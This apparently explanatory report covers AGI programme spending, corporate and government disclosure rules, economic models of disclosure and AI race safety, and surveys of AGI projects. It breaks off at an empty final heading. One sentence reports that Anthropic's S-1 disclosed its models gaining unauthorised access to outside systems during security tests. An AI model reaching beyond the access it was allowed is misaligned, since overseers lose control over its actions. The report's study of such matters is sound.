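# Corporate and government spending on AGI research, and what outsiders can know about it

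## AGI programmes, their money and who must report on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Several companies are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They spend many billions of dollars a year, and the law lets them keep most of the work secret. Governments could also run such projects, and would be better able to hide them. An AGI programme is any organised effort by a company or state whose stated or evident aim is to build AGI.

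The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the term AGI to 1997, when it served as a contrast to "expert systems", rule-based programs that worked only in narrow fields. OpenAI and others took it up again in the 2010s, and the companies have never settled on one meaning. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, instead writes about geniuses in a data centre who might design weapons or cure diseases. The lack of an agreed meaning makes AGI spending hard to track. No accounting rule contains a category for AGI, and the same servers may train a research model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

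In a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then. A programme counts as an AGI programme because of its aim, so one can ask whether it exists and how large it is without first deciding whether current methods will succeed.

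A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. To train one, a company runs a very large number of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does well on its training material. Compute means this computing work or the hardware that does it. Researchers count training compute in operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. Staff might have the model write code or run experiments, for instance, while nobody outside the company can try it.

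Compute and the people who know how to use it are expensive. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed compute, distribution and capital as what the company needed to meet demand. S&P Global (2026) described Alphabet's capital spending as going to data centres, networking and AI chips. Chip sellers and power suppliers learn something about a programme by doing business with it, and investors want to see figures before they provide money, so more outsiders know something about it as it grows.

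### How the sums grew

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. It did not publish the price, which press reports put at $400 million or more. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory and announced that donors had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Training larger models cost more than donors were giving, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a first investment of $1 billion from Microsoft.

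Those sums are now small. Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on buildings and equipment, was $52.5 billion in 2024, and in October 2025 the company expected to spend between $91 billion and $93 billion that year, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall* gives the actual total as $91.4 billion and reports a plan to spend about twice as much in 2026. By July 2026 the plan had risen to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Between July and September alone Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024 and more than the $42.3 billion in cash its businesses generated that quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The company covered the gap by borrowing and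 selling new shares.

Anthropic has grown faster from a smaller base. Investors valued it at $183 billion when *Fortune* profiled it in December 2025; in May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, as Garfinkle recounted in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026). Its initial public offering on November 19 raised a record $81.3 billion, and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion in early trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

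OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was raising $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. More investors were due to join, and by June its latest valuation was $852 billion. Another round began in the autumn and had raised $15 billion by November 12, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

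These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank AGI programmes, and none of them is the cost of trying to build AGI. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody has paid or spent that amount. Money raised may still be in the bank. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion on hand. Alphabet's capital expenditure is real spending, but it pays for machines that also serve Google's search engine and cloud customers. Commitments are promises to pay over many years. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for compute at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments of all kinds in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some running past 2031.

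### Who is owed information

An organisation's disclosure duties depend mainly on its legal form and only a little on what it builds. A few recent laws apply specifically to AI developers, but they add to much older rules about companies and governments. The rules below are US rules unless another country is named.

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and OpenAI is the largest example in AI. Private companies owe information mostly to people with a stake in them. Investors negotiate for accounts and sometimes a board seat, and usually promise to keep what they learn confidential. The tax authority receives the company's returns but keeps them secret. The public gets very little. A company that raises money privately normally files a short public notice of the amount with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, but does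 not include its accounts. OpenAI is a partial exception because a charitable foundation still controls the business, and American charities must let the public see their annual returns.

OpenAI's autumn funding round illustrates what outsiders can know about AGI funding. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, cited unnamed sources in late September who said that the company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing. The *Financial Times* later gave the target as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, then relayed a report that $11 billion had come in by November 6. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed only that the round was still open and that the new valuation was almost one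 and a half times that of March, according to *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (EconoTimes, 2026). The reports may all have been accurate when they appeared, since plans change during negotiations, but outsiders had no document to check them against.

A listed company, by contrast, must disclose information to everyone at the same time. It must publish audited accounts every year and less detailed ones every quarter, and it must announce certain important events within days. Alphabet has done this for years, and Anthropic now has to. Much of what goes into these reports depends on whether a fact is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would think it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. A new model's abilities are material only if they bear on the company's prospects. Forecasts carry less weight than accounts. In its publicly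 available *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Alphabet said that it undertook "no obligation to update" its forward-looking statements.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration document, Form S-1, and may first file a draft that only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sees. Anthropic filed its draft on June 1, 2026. Garfinkle pointed out that the public had "no real numbers yet" and that companies sometimes withdraw such drafts without anyone hearing of it. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. Anthropic published its version on October 26, almost five months after the SEC received the draft. It was the first detailed public look at the company's finances, although parts had already leaked, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

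Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, quoted that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires such a company to report to its shareholders on how it is pursuing its purpose at least every two years, but doesn't require it to publish the report.

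Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company that reports publicly on its group as a whole. The same now goes for xAI, the AI developer owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. A parent company adds its subsidiaries' costs to its own and decides what is material at the scale of the whole group, so a larger group can leave larger projects out of its accounts as separate items. A project costing $1 billion a quarter would equal about 2% of what Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment between July and September. However, Britain requires even private companies to file annual accounts, so DeepMind's British company publishes some figures that an American subsidiary could withhold.

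Government agencies are open to scrutiny by default. Congress votes on their budgets and can send in auditors, and anyone may request their records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies must release those records unless an exemption applies. This openness is why people can still argue about the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of the 1980s. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on it in pursuit of broad advances in AI, and failed on its own terms. But the exemptions cover the records that matter most here, because they allow an agency to withhold classified information and trade secrets that a company has given it. The Act does not cover the company's own files, so work that an agency buys from a contractor is harder to see than work it does itself. Details of classified programmes may go to only a few members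 of Congress.

A company's great size makes it hard to conceal that it exists and wants a lot of money, but does not by itself oblige it to publish accounts. Anthropic's history suggests that a programme that becomes expensive enough will end up in public view whatever its legal form. Garfinkle compared the company, while it was still private, to an elephant trying to hide in a zoo, and within six months it had published its accounts. But OpenAI was able to postpone its listing and keep raising billions. The $110 billion it announced in February came from private investors and is more than any company has ever raised by listing. Companies used to go public partly because private investors could not supply enough money, and it is no longer obvious that the leading AI companies face that limit.

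### What an outsider may want to know

An outsider may want to know whether a programme exists, how large it is, what its models can do, and how safely the people in charge run it. These are separate questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another. An electricity contract, for example, indicates a programme's size but not its safety.

Outsiders can usually tell that a company has an AGI programme, because the company needs investors, customers and staff, and advertises for all of them. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to the companies' pitch for investment. If that is right, an announcement is good evidence that a company aims to build AGI but poor evidence of how close it is. Even a well-known company can have projects that no outsider has heard of. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals may have an incentive to say nothing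 about its programme.

The size of an AGI programme can be measured in money, staff and compute. Ordinary disclosure rules are most informative about size, because investors care about costs, but it is difficult to decide what to count. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, including people who do not work on building models. Similarly, total capital expenditure does not show how much compute went into training the next model rather than serving customers.

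The size of a company's budget is also a poor guide to what its models can do. In June 2026 Axios judged Anthropic to be leading the AI race, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, though by Mowshowitz's figures it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money by the autumn. That comparison is rough, because Anthropic also spends its revenue and rents much of its compute. Outsiders can test a released model directly, but for a model deployed only internally they depend on what the company chooses or is required to disclose. The gap in capability between the two may be large or small at any given moment.

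How safely a company runs its programme is the hardest of the four for outsiders to learn. It depends on things like how thoroughly staff test a model before using it, how well they guard it against theft, and whether anyone has the power to stop a project and would do so. Rules written for investors cover these matters only where a failure would cost shareholders money. They can still produce useful disclosures, such as Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. But a company that reports no such incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

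## Economic theory of disclosure and secrecy in a technology race

Companies publish some information that no law requires, and keep other information secret even when investors would like to see it. Economists have studied when a company should disclose information voluntarily and when it should keep it secret. Other researchers have studied whether competitors racing to build a dangerous technology behave more safely when they know more about each other. Both groups use small mathematical models, which show which facts about a company or a race matter most but can't predict what OpenAI will publish next year.

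### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it, because buyers will count the apples later and can enforce a guarantee. But he can say nothing, or something vague like "at least six".

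If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low. Economists call this unraveling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits both men with the general result that someone who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything.

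In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith illustrates the process with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would gain by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the remaining silent students falls to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the lowest grade average.

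In Grossman's model, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. This result depends on demanding conditions. Disclosure must be free, buyers must be able to check it afterwards, they must know that the seller has the information, and the seller must care what they will pay. If AI companies met these conditions, outsiders would have little to worry about.

An auditor can check an AI company's revenue or count its chips, but many of the claims people care about most are harder to check. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim was a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's claim that it is two years from AGI is also uncheckable. Unraveling does not work on such claims because a company with good news cannot prove it.

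### Adding a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model in which a company loses something by disclosing information. The loss could be an auditor's fee, but the more interesting case is harm from rivals who learn something useful. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), the manager in this model discloses information above some threshold of quality and withholds anything below it.

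A simple case shows where the threshold falls. Let a company's quality, and so its value, be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost *c*. A company of quality *x* that discloses is worth *x* − *c*. Investors value a silent company at the average quality of all silent companies. If every company below a threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so

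*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

At *c* = 0.1 the threshold is 0.2. The lowest fifth of companies stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.1. A company of quality 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 if it disclosed, so it stays silent too. At *c* = 0.25 half of all companies are silent. At *c* = 0.5 all of them are silent, since even the best would be left with 0.5 after disclosing, which is what investors already assume a silent company is worth. In each case investors value silent companies correctly on average, but they can't tell one from another.

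Disclosure leaves companies worse off on average, and Smith points out that a company would rather commit in advance never to disclose. At *c* = 0.1, four fifths of companies disclose and lose 0.1 each by doing so, which leaves the average company with 0.42. If none of them could disclose, the average would be 0.5. Disclosure may still benefit society, because what a company loses by informing its rivals may be a gain for the rivals and their customers. A legislature could therefore reasonably want more disclosure than companies would choose.

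In newer models, all companies can disclose even when disclosure is costly. The formula *t* = 2*c* assumes that every company pays the same cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) lets the cost vary, and proves that full disclosure can survive as long as every company, after paying, is worth at least as much as one with the worst possible news. For instance, all companies could still disclose if disclosure cost each of them a fifth of its value instead of a flat 0.1. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) assumes that investors make errors interpreting what they read. In that model, companies disclose everything until the cost reaches a critical level, and in some circumstances a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

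Companies may also stay silent when disclosure is free if investors are unsure whether the companies have anything to report, as Ronald Dye argued in 1985. Suppose half of companies have no information about their own quality and cannot prove that they have none. On the same 0 to 1 scale, the equation in Smith's lecture gives a threshold of about 0.41. Companies that know their quality is below the threshold say nothing, and investors cannot distinguish them from uninformed companies. Even if only one company in ten is uninformed, the threshold is 0.24.

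Dye's model seems to fit safety information better than Verrecchia's. Outsiders know that a company has its own revenue figures, but they often don't know whether it has tested an AI system for a particular danger, so its silence may mean either a bad result or no test. If a rule required companies to state which tests they had run, investors and customers could again treat a missing result as bad news.

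### What more money does

Funding affects both the value of a company and the cost of disclosing that value to rivals. Suppose the best possible company is worth *V* instead of 1, and disclosure costs *C*. The share of companies that stay silent is then 2*C*/*V*. If a tenfold increase in funding multiplies both *V* and *C* by ten, the share does not change. More funding leads to more secrecy only if the cost of disclosure grows faster than the value of the company.

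*Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies the case where the cost of disclosure rises with the amount of private knowledge a company has. Older models treated the two as independent. In AI they may well rise together. A better training method was worth little to rivals that could not afford to use it, but several now own enough chips to apply one within weeks. If the cost does rise with knowledge, the companies that could teach outsiders the most also have the most to lose by disclosing what they know.

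The need for outside capital encourages disclosure. In Verrecchia's model, managers care only about the price investors would pay today. That is close to true of a company about to sell shares, and much less true of one with plenty of cash. Suppose a company gives today's price a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, when it compares a better price with the harm from disclosure. The threshold becomes 2*c*/*w*, so at *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.5 the lowest two fifths stay silent instead of the lowest fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly had to persuade outside investors, while Google DeepMind could for years rely on Alphabet's profits.

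The basic model assumes a single audience, but a private company can persuade investors by giving them information in confidence, which keeps it from rivals at least until someone leaks it. The need for capital therefore leads companies to inform the public mainly when they raise money on the stock market.

Whether a company discloses good news also depends on how rivals would respond. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors, such as a big technical advance, from good news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a type of product. A company has a strong reason to announce the first kind and some reason to hide the second. This would explain why AI companies advertise their test scores but say little about how they achieved them. Companies now have less reason to hide strong demand, because new competitors don't need OpenAI's sales figures to know that people will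 pay for AI. In the economic models, companies gain little from secrecy when rivals would enter the market anyway.

There is some evidence that real companies behave like this. Smith cites studies in which companies often blacked out parts of contracts they had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and withheld results for separate parts of the business. But he also cites a 2020 study which found that such models cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. Anthropic probably disclosed security incidents in its S-1 partly because it feared such lawsuits.

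### A model of a race to build AI

The disclosure models cover gains and losses to companies and investors, but other people are also affected if rivals respond to news by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters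 a lot compared with corner-cutting, because going from complete safety to no precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. One example has two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 2/2, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.
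- **Each team knows only its own capability.** It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. Averaged over all the possible winners, the risk is 1/3.
- **Everyone knows everything.** Only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, again up to 1, and the average risk is 5/12.

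Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.4. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If the two can see how close they are, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If the rival's capability were 0.5 instead, the same knowledge would let the leader take full precautions. Such knowledge makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and with these numbers the increase in risk outweighs the reduction.

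Armstrong and colleagues stressed in their abstract that information increases the danger. Their formulas give a more mixed answer if one changes the numbers:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if teams know only themselves | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
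| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. But in the second row, where there is less enmity and a greater reward for cutting corners, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. With five teams, the risk is high whatever they know, and the number of teams affects it far more than information does.

The 2013 paper described real AI research as close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. This is hard to defend now that companies can test each other's released models, though not the ones used only internally. AI companies today are therefore somewhere between the last two columns, and the paper's model gives no general answer for that comparison.

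The model's other assumptions fit AI companies only in part. As the model assumes, several teams are competing and each wants to win. But it also assumes that the race has a single finish line, that the team with the highest score always reaches it first, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and any of them could have a serious accident along the way.

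### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their racers are two states. Each has a performance *k*, again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and has nothing to do with enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the highest score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

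In the main example, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities if *m* is below 6, and safer when each knows only its own if *m* is above 6. States that don't know their rivals' capabilities may gamble because they fear they are behind, while states that know they are nearly equal cut corners to get ahead. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps little even in a close race, so the danger from openness shrinks faster than the danger from secrecy.

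Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Nobody could check Khrushchev's boast, just as nobody could check the ulcer doctor's. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, where everyone could see it. This proof of Soviet ability started a race too, because it turned out that the two countries were close. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by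 1990 without setting off a race.

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. They were chosen to illustrate it, and the size of each gap and how much each side knew have to be judged in hindsight.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected it to be low early in a field, when researchers don't know what will work, and high near the end. Writing in 2023, they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned that unfounded hype could make a race more dangerous. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, this makes it more likely that AI is approaching the stage where revealing capabilities to rivals does harm.

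They also considered a race in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, which is closer to the position of AI companies. Each side then bears only part of the danger it creates, so it spends less on safety, and knowing more about its rival does not solve this problem. If both sides contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, each side's safety falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered, assuming that it was not already at the maximum.

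The models also assume that a competitor who is hopelessly behind will stop taking risks, which may not be true of people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people raced for at least five rounds, choosing between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but added to their own risk. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This was only a game, and a company has boards, lawyers and customers to restrain it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling a weaker company about its rival's lead will make it take fewer risks.

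A leader might instead offer the weaker side something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the leader shares other discoveries and the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology. Whether such an agreement works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is, so both sides would need a reliable way to judge the gap.

### Which things to disclose, and to whom

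The models treat information as a single thing that rivals either have or lack. Bostrom considered the kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried most about openness on algorithms and source code, because it lets more teams catch up with the leader. If making an advanced AI safe took six months of work after the system was otherwise finished, a team with a long lead could do that work, but a team in a close race that did it would lose first place to a less careful one. A team with close rivals would also struggle to use a safety measure that made its AI run a hundred times slower.

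He was much more positive about openness on safety techniques, which he thought "unambiguously good" so long as it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. Competitors who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to cut corners, and in the race models this expectation amounts to lower enmity. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help society prepare and governments decide when to step in, but might also speed up the race.

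Bostrom's case for secrecy holds only if the leader would use its lead to be careful. If a company would use the lead to launch products sooner, the public gains nothing from protecting that lead. Outsiders can't tell which a company would do unless it discloses something about its plans and how it makes decisions. Its own assurances are weak evidence because, as Bostrom observed, most groups will think they are unusually altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are.

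National security is another reason to keep technical details secret. Soviet spying probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, and American physicists began to conceal their work on fission only around 1940. But secrecy between enemies also has dangers. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information might not have slowed the American project much, however, since it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. For AI, the national security argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and model files. It is weak for figures such as total spending, because knowing them doesn't help a rival build anything, though it may encourage the rival to spend more.

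The effects on competition between companies are less clear. Publishing research lets others use it at once and saves them from repeating the work. Bostrom noted that a rule forcing companies to publish could reduce the profit from new ideas, and therefore the amount of research. But researchers like to publish, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire them.

Much of the public argument about openness in AI is about whether companies should release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the benefits of open systems "overwhelming". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that release should depend on how risky each model is. Neither position settles how much a company should disclose about its programme, which is a separate decision. Anthropic now publishes its accounts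 and keeps its weights secret, but a company could also release its weights and keep its accounts private.

Advocates of public accountability point out that an AI disaster could harm people who have no say in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy and so make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people justifiably fear letting a few people create AGI and choose its values. Someone could accept all the equations above and still think the public is entitled to know what risks a company is taking on its behalf, even if disclosure makes the race somewhat closer.

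Safety is another argument for outside scrutiny. Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is, because they get constant feedback on what it can do. If so, outsiders' criticism should improve safety more than it improves performance.

The race model gives some support to scrutiny, provided that the people who receive the information can act on it. If an inspector could make both teams in the first row of the table take full precautions, the more capable team would still win, and the risk would fall from 42% to zero. Before learning its capability, each team could also expect a higher average payoff, 0.5 with the inspector compared with about 0.29 in the race where everyone knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues did not include an inspector, but these results follow from their assumptions.

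The inspector would need to see each team's precautions, but the two rivals would not need to see each other's, and nobody would have to publish an algorithm. Inspection could therefore make the teams much more accountable without helping their competitors much. The inspector would need real powers and the skill to judge precautions that are far harder to measure than a single number *s*, and it could inspect only the programmes it knew about. If everything it saw stayed confidential, the public would also have to decide whether to trust the inspector with little evidence to go on.

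## Surveys of AGI projects and scores of what companies publish

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72, in 37 countries. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford University has scored the main AI companies on how much they disclose. Both groups relied on information that the developers chose to make public.

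### How GCRI found and described the projects

The 2020 team read the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the papers from AGI conferences. They ran keyword searches on Google, on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They searched mostly in English. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a change to its website. They did not require evidence of technical progress, because a project might do its research in private.

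Deciding what to count was harder. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, is the method behind today's frontier models. The team included a deep learning project only if its developers explicitly said they wanted to build AGI, because there was too much deep learning research to go through project by project. A company working on very general models could therefore be left off the list if it didn't say that AGI was its goal. Many developers claimed to be working on AGI but showed little other sign of it, and the team put them on a separate list outside the 72.

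For each project the team recorded seven attributes:

- the type of institution that hosted it
- the country that led it and any partner countries
- whether it shared its code
- whether it had military connections
- its stated goals
- how far it engaged with safety
- its size

About half of the projects belonged to private companies, and almost half were in the United States. Five were in China. Most of the projects were doing no visible work on safety. The team could identify military connections for only nine projects, even though they defined a connection so broadly that a military research agency's grant for basic science counted. They recorded the connection as unspecified for most of the others, since a project whose website doesn't mention the military may still have ties to it.

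Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded goals only when developers stated them. Few companies named profit as a goal, though the researchers noted that many probably did want it. No developer in the sample named military advantage. The stated goals are therefore best read as a record of how developers wanted to appear in 2020.

### Staff numbers as a stand-in for capacity

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a project's capacity to build AGI mattered more than its size. But capacity depends on things like funding, computing power and staff talent, which developers often did not report. Staff numbers were easier to find, since many projects named their people on a website and the researchers could look for the rest on LinkedIn. They therefore used size as a rough proxy for capacity, adjusting it for publications and other signs where they could, and warned that the proxy might mislead.

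The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build some of the world's most capable models, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both academic efforts to simulate brains, produced no frontier models. Staff numbers were thus a poor guide to which large project would matter. They also could not show how much the large projects differed in size, because the top category included every project with about 50 or more full-time staff.

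Staff numbers would be an even worse guide to spending now. Anthropic's estimated compute commitments come to roughly $150 million for each of its 5,300 employees, but the survey's method would place it in the same category as a laboratory with 60 people and a few rented servers.

### What the second survey revealed about the first

The 2020 team searched more widely than Baum had in 2017 and applied the wider search to both years. They found 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed at least 25 of them, more than a third. On the corrected figures, the number of projects grew by 3% in three years, from 70 to 72, as 13 stopped and 15 started. Comparing only the two surveys' headline counts would give growth of 60%.

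Most of the projects new in the second survey belonged to small or medium-sized private companies, so Baum had not missed another project on the scale of DeepMind. He could not have found all of the new projects by searching harder, because some developers put up a website only after 2017 and mentioned on it that they had started earlier. The 2020 survey must likewise have missed projects that were not yet public, and Fitzgerald and colleagues described their count of 72 as a lower bound.

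The true number of projects in 2020 would be about 112 if the second survey found the same share of them as the first, and lower if it found a larger share, which is likely because the second search was better. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals in one catch, then counting how many of them turn up in a second. That method wouldn't be reliable here because it needs two independent catches, and the 2020 team started from Baum's list.

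Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2020, so it leaves out Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, founded in 2023. A new survey would also need a different rule for what to include. The 2020 survey required developers to say they wanted to build AGI, which kept the list short. Many more companies now use the term, partly because investors like it, so the same rule would let in many that are not building frontier models.

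### Does finding no government project mean there was none?

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and took this as a sign that no government was "aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage". The strength of this evidence depends on how likely their search was to find such a project if one existed.

Suppose someone thought before the survey that there was a 10% chance of a large government AGI programme. If the survey would have found nine out of ten such programmes, finding none should lower that estimate to about 1%. If it would have found only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. Nine in ten is closer to the truth for programmes that governments have announced, but even one in ten is probably too high for classified programmes, whose staff would not list them on Crunchbase or present them at an AGI conference. Fitzgerald and colleagues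 noted that military research is often classified.

The survey's definitions weaken the inference further. The team classified projects by host institution rather than funder, so the Human Brain Project counted as academic even though the European Commission had funded it heavily in the hope of economic benefits. A defence laboratory that used deep learning for general purposes but never mentioned AGI would not have qualified for the list.

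The 2017 list included a project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. By 2020 the project's leader had left, and Fitzgerald and colleagues moved it to the inactive list because they saw no further activity. It had most likely ended, but they could not rule out from public information that it had continued in secret.

The survey supports the narrower claim that in 2020 no government was openly running its own large project that it described as AGI. The broader conclusion may also have been correct at the time, but showing that would require other kinds of evidence.

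### Scoring companies on what they disclose

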